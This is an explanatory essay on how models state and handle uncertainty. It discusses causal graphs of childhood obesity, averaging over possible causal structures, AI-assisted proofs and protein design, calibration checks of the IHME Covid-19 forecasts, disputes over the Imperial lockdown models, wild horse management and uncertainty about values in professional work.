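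An arrow in the graph can have a high probability even when the effect it represents is small. Zhu and colleagues estimate that, at ages eight to nine, an increase of one standard deviation in socio-economic status lowers a child's BMI score by about 0.06 standard deviations. They nevertheless conclude that childhood obesity is "largely a function of socio-economic status", and Cripps says the graph "clearly shows" that childhood obesity is a by-product of social disadvantage. Socio-economic status is central in the graph, which supports the idea that it influences many other factors, but its estimated effect on weight is small.

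Cripps's caveats also weaken the conclusion. Different graphs can imply the same pattern of associations. If all the arrows in the example were reversed, or if the parents' BMI caused both of the other factors, the link between status and the child's BMI would still disappear among parents of equal BMI. For the type of model Zhu and colleagues used, no amount of such data can show which of these graphs is correct.

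Omitted factors can also mislead. A gene that raises the weight of both parent and child would produce an association between their BMIs. Helping the parent lose weight would then help the child less than the arrow suggests, or not at all. The 99.6% depends on the assumption that the data include every relevant common cause, which Cripps says is "rarely met". She concludes that only an experiment can confirm a cause. Zhu and colleagues know of no study that has improved parents' education and then measured their children's weight by mid-childhood or adolescence.

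*A longitudinal causal graph analysis investigating modifiable risk factors and obesity*, which followed 5,112 European children, had somewhat different results. It used the order of events to help decide which way the arrows in its graph pointed, and found only indirect possible paths from early physical activity and media use to obesity six years later. Each Australian graph describes a single point in time, so both results could be right.

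Doubt about the direction of an arrow can change a decision. In an invented example, a programme costs 4 and brings in 10 if X causes Y, but brings in nothing if Y causes X. The probability that X causes Y is 0.45. A planner who picks the likelier graph assumes that Y causes X and does nothing. A planner who averages over both graphs, using the expected-utility rule, gets

0.45 × 10 − 4 = 0.5

and goes ahead. The two planners disagree only if the probability is between 0.4 and 0.5. If the programme cost 1, they would disagree anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5.

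Kaptein (2025), in *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*, finds that averaging of this kind helps most when the direction is quite uncertain, the possible directions call for very different actions, and the wrong action would lead to much worse results. In 6,400 simulated runs, averaging gave better results overall than picking one graph, especially with small samples. The simulated data contained curves or uneven noise that gave clues about direction. Kaptein ran no simulations for yes-or-no treatments like the invented programme, because no method yet estimates the probability of each direction well in that case. Inaccurate probabilities can also make averaging worse than picking one graph. For example, if the 0.45 should have been 0.35, the second planner's programme loses 0.5 on average.

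Language models could help settle what data alone can't. Their training text includes many reports of experiments, so they may be able to supply the direction of an arrow, as the experts did for Zhu and colleagues. Cripps suggests using them to summarise existing knowledge as a starting point for the Bayesian calculation. Claude Opus 5 did well on one measure in the tests by Igoe and colleagues, which is some recent evidence of related abilities. However, the models in those tests had experimental results to work with, which is easier than having only a survey like the Australian one.

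### Scientific discovery

In 2024 Cripps wrote that predictive AI models "are not game changers in scientific discovery". She argued that they contain no model of the world and usually ignore uncertainty. A deep learning system might predict the movements of the stars, she said, without discovering gravity. She did praise the use of machine learning in 2023 to read the word "purple" on a scroll that the eruption of Vesuvius had carbonised.

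For mathematics, that judgement is now out of date. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted standard assumptions about the limits on how fast a computer can solve two problems, telling whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero and finding the shortest routes between all the points in a network. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. There has been progress in biology too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reported laboratory evidence that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs bound to five targets. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

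In both fields, people can check the answer without trusting the model's confidence. A mathematician or a computer can check each step of a proof, and a failed attempt wastes only time and computing power. A laboratory can test many proteins and keep the ones that work. With an 11% success rate, ten designs have about a 69% chance of including at least one that binds, assuming they succeed or fail independently.

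A government deciding how to reduce childhood obesity can't sort good answers from bad ones so easily. It may wait a decade for the result and, without a trial, still not know what would have happened without the policy. If two causal graphs fit its data equally well, a more capable model can't identify the right one from those data alone. Such a model could still help by bringing in knowledge from elsewhere or designing a better experiment. The protein result also depended on experiments, which fits Cripps's view of how scientists confirm causes.

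Confidence matters even when answers are easy to check, because researchers must choose which problems to attempt. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave a probability for each, then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. When a settled problem was compared with an unsettled one, the settled problem had the higher probability about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probabilities would therefore help somewhat in deciding what to try first, but this figure measures only how well they ranked the problems, not whether they were calibrated.

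Cripps wants systems that combine predictive and causal AI. In a talk published in UTS's *How AI working together with human intelligence can enhance scientific discovery* (2023), she called predictive AI "enormously important" and said that causal AI wouldn't be a game changer on its own. Her plan for managing wild horses, for example, would use deep learning to measure damage to the park from images, and a Bayesian calculation to choose what to measure next.

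Some existing methods already mix the classes. A *physics-informed neural network* learns by minimising a weighted sum of two errors:

L = w₁ L_data + w₂ L_physics

The first error measures how far the network's answer is from the observations, and the second measures how far it departs from a known physical law. Cripps compares the first to a likelihood and the second to a prior. The answer can still depart slightly from the law if that fits the data better, and the network's weights remain hard to interpret. AI agents of 2026 also don't fit neatly into one of her classes when they write code, run it and revise their ideas after seeing the result, because her definition of causal AI includes algorithms that use experiments to find causes.

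## Whether stated uncertainty is accurate and whether people can use it

In spring 2020, Cripps and several other statisticians checked a Covid-19 model by comparing its forecasts of the next day's deaths with the actual numbers. The model came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American research institute, and was mentioned at White House press conferences. It predicted daily deaths in every US state for the next four months, with a 95% prediction interval around each number.

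In *Learning as We Go*, Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020) measured *coverage*, the share of actual outcomes that fall inside the intervals. They compared the intervals for each state's deaths the next day with the deaths that Johns Hopkins University then reported. If the 95% intervals had been accurate, deaths in two or three states would have fallen outside them on a typical day.

| Version of the model | Dates checked | States inside the next-day interval |
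|---|---|---|
| Initial | 30 March to 2 April | 24% to 49% |
| April revisions | Six dates, 4 to 29 April | 74% to 100% |
| May revision | 2 May | 45% |

In the initial version, 51% to 76% of states had death counts outside their 95% prediction intervals, when about 5% should have. The errors also changed direction overnight. On 30 March, 47% of states had fewer deaths than the lower limit of their interval, and the next day 51% had more than the upper limit. Forecasts made closer to the date were sometimes worse. For 1 April, the intervals predicted three days ahead contained the actual count in 43% of states, while those predicted one day ahead did so in 24%.

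Coverage improved in April mainly because IHME's intervals became much wider. The point predictions were no more accurate than before. When the May revision narrowed the intervals, coverage fell again, and most of the misses were states where fewer people had died than the model predicted.

IHME's model at the time was a conventional statistical model that fitted a curve to the death counts and attached an interval to every prediction, so the failure Cripps found was not specific to neural networks. In the University of Sydney's *US COVID-19 deaths "poorly predicted" by IHME model* (2020), she explained that poor coverage means the stated uncertainty is too small, the point prediction is wrong, or both.

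Some readers of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog defended the model when he posted the results in *Hey! Let’s check the calibration of some coronavirus forecasts*. One argued that the swings came from the data, because many states were reporting only a few deaths a day and their counts fluctuated around the model's smooth predictions. Another reader downloaded IHME's figures and found a day with a predicted range of 129 to 131 deaths. Even if 130 were the right average and deaths were independent of each other, the count would fall within that range only about one day in ten.

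The first reader may well be right about the cause, but the intervals were still wrong for daily deaths. A range that narrow can describe only the underlying trend, like the position of the line in Cripps's café example, but a hospital has to cope with the actual number of patients. Marchant and colleagues make a similar point about the May version of the model, which IHME fitted to smoothed death counts.

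### Accurate but too wide

A third reader pointed out that coverage is easy to fake. A forecaster could predict "between zero and infinity" for 48 states and something absurd for the other two, and would get 96% coverage every day. Statisticians can prevent this by scoring width and misses together. For a 95% interval from *l* to *u*, a standard score is

(*u* − *l*) + 40 × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

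and lower is better. The 40 is 2 divided by 0.05, the share of outcomes that should fall outside. Suppose 700 people die. An interval of 600 to 650 scores 2,050, because it is narrow but wrong. An interval of 300 to 2,000 scores 1,700, and one of 550 to 850 scores 300.

The width of an uncertainty interval matters because preparing for a wider range costs more. If a hospital system expects to need 10,000 beds, and each missing bed does nine times as much harm as each spare one, it should prepare enough beds to have a 90% chance of meeting demand. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, that means about 10,650 beds when the 95% interval runs from 9,000 to 11,000, and about 13,270 when it runs from 5,000 to 15,000.

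Marchant and colleagues say the April intervals may be too wide to be useful for policy. That is a little harsh, because the hospital system can still get a definite answer from the wide interval and would be worse off with a narrow one that was wrong. An interval's width is a fault only if the available data could have supported a narrower one.

*A Case Study in Model Failure?* (Chin, Samia and colleagues, 2020), another paper that Cripps co-wrote, tested four models in New York State between 25 March and 5 June. IHME's April intervals were wide, on the order of 300 to 2,000 daily deaths, yet contained only 74% of the outcomes. Across all four models, 10.2% of point predictions came within 10% of the death count used to train the model. Only the Los Alamos National Laboratory model came reasonably close to 95% coverage, and its first forecast appeared on 16 April, after the state had made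 its main decisions.

Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed number to predict. The models used three different records of daily deaths in New York, which disagreed substantially. One record showed a negative number of deaths on 19 April because of a correction to earlier figures.

The same paper describes the harm a bad forecast of hospital demand can do. Between 25 and 31 March, IHME predicted how many intensive care beds New York would be using on 1 April. Its intervals were 5,000 to 15,000 beds wide, but the predictions were so high that every interval missed the actual number. Under a directive of 25 March, hospitals discharged more than 4,500 Covid-19 patients to nursing homes to free beds for a surge, and more than 5,800 people died in the state's nursing homes. Chin and colleagues think many of these deaths might have been avoidable. IHME published its first forecast on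 the day of the directive, so that forecast is unlikely to have prompted the directive, but the case still shows the harm that overestimating demand can do, whatever the source of the estimate.

They recommend that forecasts pass real-time performance tests, set in advance as in a clinical trial, before officials rely on them. Testing forecasts of next-day deaths would have been quick, since four days of data were enough to show that the initial intervals were inaccurate.

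IHME replaced its model during May, and in July its researchers compared the new version with models from other groups. For forecasts released in June, the new version had a median error of 6.4% in total deaths after four weeks, slightly better than the next best model's 6.5%. Its point predictions had improved, but this does not answer the earlier criticism. The comparison measured error in cumulative deaths, which include everyone who had died before the forecast. If 1,000 people have already died and a model predicts 100 more when 200 more die, it misses half the new deaths, but its error in the total is only 8.3%. The median error also does not measure whether the intervals were accurate.

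### Two models of lockdown

Cripps's example of model uncertainty is the dispute over Imperial College London's two models. The researchers could check predicted deaths against real ones, but they could not check the numbers they cared about most, because no one can observe how many people would have died without a lockdown.

Both models estimate R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below. Leaving out an adjustment for individual countries, the first model is

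R = R₀ × exp(−Σ αₖIₖ)

R₀ is the value at the start, Iₖ is 1 if measure *k* (such as a school closure) is in force and 0 if not, and αₖ is the strength of that measure. A lockdown with α = 1.6 cuts R by 80%. In this model R can change only on the day a government introduces or lifts a measure, so if frightened people start staying at home voluntarily, the resulting fall in R appears as the effect of some measure.

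The second model replaces the measures with Google's data on how much people were moving, and lets R drift from week to week. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19* (Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020), which Cripps co-authored, applied both models to the same European countries. For the UK, the first model estimated that R fell from 3.39 to 0.68 at lockdown. The second estimated that R had already fallen to 1.11 when lockdown began, with a 95% range of 0.75 to 1.60. Of the ten countries in the original study that locked down, the second model put R before lockdown below 1 in four, between 1 and 1.3 in three, and higher in Belgium, France and Spain.

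The second model still fit better on standard measures that penalise complexity. The preprint concluded that the claimed benefits of lockdown appeared "grossly exaggerated". It also accused the Imperial team of selective reporting, because the team had been using both kinds of model before it published the first. *Effect Estimates of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions are Non-Robust* (Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2021), the version published in the Journal of Clinical Epidemiology, is more cautious. It concludes that the impacts of lockdown are "uncertain and highly model dependent".

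The cautious version is right, because a lockdown can save many lives even if R is already close to 1. If one country's R stays at the UK's 1.11 and another locks down and cuts its R to 0.7, the first will have about ten times as many new infections after five rounds of transmission. The second model's estimate of R on the eve of lockdown shows how much had changed by then, but not whether people would have kept their distance without an order.

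There is also a problem of cause and effect. A lockdown works largely by reducing movement:

lockdown → movement → infections

Once a model includes movement, much of lockdown's effect will be counted as an effect of movement. The Imperial team proposed a third model that included both lockdown and movement, and found that lockdown still mattered. Chin and colleagues added the other measures to it, but warned against drawing conclusions from such a model because measures and movement affect each other. With data to 5 May, the 95% range for lockdown's coefficient was −0.23 to 4.25, which for lockdown alone means anything from an 11% rise in R to a 97% fall. The paper correctly calls this not statistically significant, but the data could hardly distinguish a useless lockdown from one that almost stopped the virus. With data to 12 July, the range narrowed to a fall of between 11% and 61%.

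Seth Flaxman, who led the original Imperial study, complained about this kind of misreading of a different paper in *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021), another post on Gelman's blog. He said the media often turn a lack of evidence for an effect into evidence of no effect. By then, he said, there had been enough second and third lockdowns to see their effects "with the naked eye". But his colleague Samir Bhatt thought the data still could not settle whether it mattered that the restrictions were mandatory. In *Semi-Mechanistic Bayesian modeling of COVID-19 with Renewal Processes* (2020), Bhatt, Ferguson and colleagues maintain that the later course of the epidemic bore out their original estimates, but acknowledge that the effects of government measures and of movement are hard to separate.

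Other researchers have supported part of the criticism. *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* explains that Imperial's first model began with a prior favouring a few large changes in R over several small ones. When governments introduced measures days apart and the data could not separate their effects, this prior pushed the model towards a single large effect. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* found that different methods gave quite different estimates for the United States, and that methods without an explicit comparison group tended to overestimate the effects of government measures because people were also changing their behaviour voluntarily.

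Imperial estimated that interventions of all kinds had averted 3.1 million deaths in 11 countries, with a range of 2.8 to 3.5 million. That range left out model uncertainty, so Cripps is justified in calling for more of the uncertainty to be quantified. In her lecture, however, she says that the better-fitting models showed "little or no benefit from lockdown", a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

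### From the forecast to the decision

On 24 March 2020, New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, said that he operated on facts, data, numbers and projections. Two months later he said of the experts' projections, "They were all wrong." Chin, Samia and colleagues open their New York paper with both statements. The statements are consistent with Cripps's warning that institutions lose public trust if they hide how little they know, but one politician's change of mind is weak evidence about the public.

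Uncertainty can also disappear after the modellers have stated it. In November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* announced that lockdowns had "undoubtedly saved lives" and that, according to modelling, locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July 2020. In GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, an Inquiry spokesperson admits that the summary was "too definitive" in describing the 23,000 figure as established. The summary had left out the uncertainty of the modelling and the report's more careful wording.

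The same thing could happen to an accurate interval from an AI system, especially if the person who decides reads only a summary. In the visa case, officials saw a colour and no probability. Cripps and Durrant-Whyte admit that honesty is hard when stakeholders "demand certainty" and often treat stated uncertainty as a sign that the model has failed. They say data scientists are responsible for fixing this, but do not say how. They also cite no experiment showing that people trust an institution more, or decide better, when it states its uncertainty.

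### Wild horses and missing models

Cripps and Durrant-Whyte use the term *knowledge uncertainty* for cases where there is no useful model and often little data. In the lecture, Cripps says that probability can't express it because people don't know enough to state probabilities. Her example is the wild horses in Kosciuszko National Park in New South Wales, which damage the park's ecology but have heritage value for part of the community. Durrant-Whyte was closely involved in the state's plan to manage them.

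A helicopter survey in 2020 put the number of horses between 9,000 and 22,000, with 14,000 as the quoted figure. This is ordinary parameter uncertainty, and better counting can reduce it. The damage the horses do is harder to quantify. As of 2022, Cripps and Durrant-Whyte knew of no experiment that measured it and few if any models linking it to the number of horses. Deer and other invasive animals also damage the same places.

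The two authors suggest starting with what people do know. Rehoming can take about 350 horses a year, and they calculate that a herd of about 3,000 produces that many foals, so that is the largest herd that rehoming alone could keep from growing. These figures imply annual growth of about 11.7%. If the true rate were 15%, the limit would be about 2,300, and at 8% it would be about 4,400.

This simple calculation shows that rehoming is not enough, despite the poor count. At 11.7%, a herd of 9,000 grows by about 1,050 a year and a herd of 22,000 by about 2,570, so the answer is the same at both ends of the survey's range. A better count has no value for that decision, but it matters a great deal for deciding how many horses to remove, since reaching 3,000 means removing 6,000 in one case and 19,000 in the other. The calculation does not show whether 3,000 horses would be good for the park.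 People can manage that number by rehoming, but the ecosystem might be able to bear more or fewer.

The plan is then to collect the most useful data first and adjust the decision as the data arrive. Drones would count the horses continuously, and the public would see the count in real time. But Cripps proposes to choose the data by expected information gain, and that formula needs a probability for every possible answer. If knowledge uncertainty rules out probabilities, the formula can't be used. The method suits the search for granite because good physical models exist for it. For the horses, somebody would first have to use judgement to choose what to measure, and could switch to the formula once early results supported a rough model.

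### Uncertainty about values

In *Beyond Quantification*, Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the uncertainty in professional work arises because people can legitimately interpret the same situation in different ways. They call this *hermeneutic uncertainty* and distinguish it from gaps in knowledge, which more information could fill. A doctor might reasonably put a 70% chance on a bacterial infection. But when a patient keeps returning with vague, changing complaints that might point to domestic abuse, the doctor has to decide whether to ask about it directly, given the risks, and what to write in the record. Delacroix and colleagues say that a percentage does not suit these questions, and that a system offering only percentages could weaken the doctor's ability to notice them.

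They would have the system prompt the doctor to consider giving the patient more time to talk. For a teacher, it might mark which comments on an essay concern grammar and which involve a contested cultural interpretation. Professionals would decide together how a system should express such doubts. In an interview with Flynn (2026) in *Beyond Quantification*, Delacroix imagines a general practitioner flagging an answer that left out important diagnostic tools, then working out with other GPs how the system should show that an answer is incomplete.

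In her fourth category, Cripps accepts that some uncertainty cannot be given as a probability. There is no model for the horses in her example, but she hopes that data will eventually supply one. Delacroix and colleagues, by contrast, describe questions that would remain open even with perfect data. In Cripps's framework, these belong under utility. Two people could agree on every probability about the horses and still want different herds, because one cares more about alpine plants and the other about heritage. The equation gives each of them a best action but does not determine whose utility the government should use. It also assumes that they already know what they want, whereas Delacroix and colleagues think that professionals often work out their values by discussing the case.

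The two positions are compatible in the doctor's case. The likelihood of abuse, given a pattern of visits, is a factual question, and a calibrated answer would help the doctor decide whether to ask about it. A 5% chance might be enough if a careful question does little harm and silence could leave someone in danger. The doctor and patient should decide how to weigh those harms and what to put in a record that an abusive partner might see. Delacroix and colleagues' position paper reports no trial of their proposals, so it is unknown whether their prompts would lead doctors to better decisions than a plain probability would.
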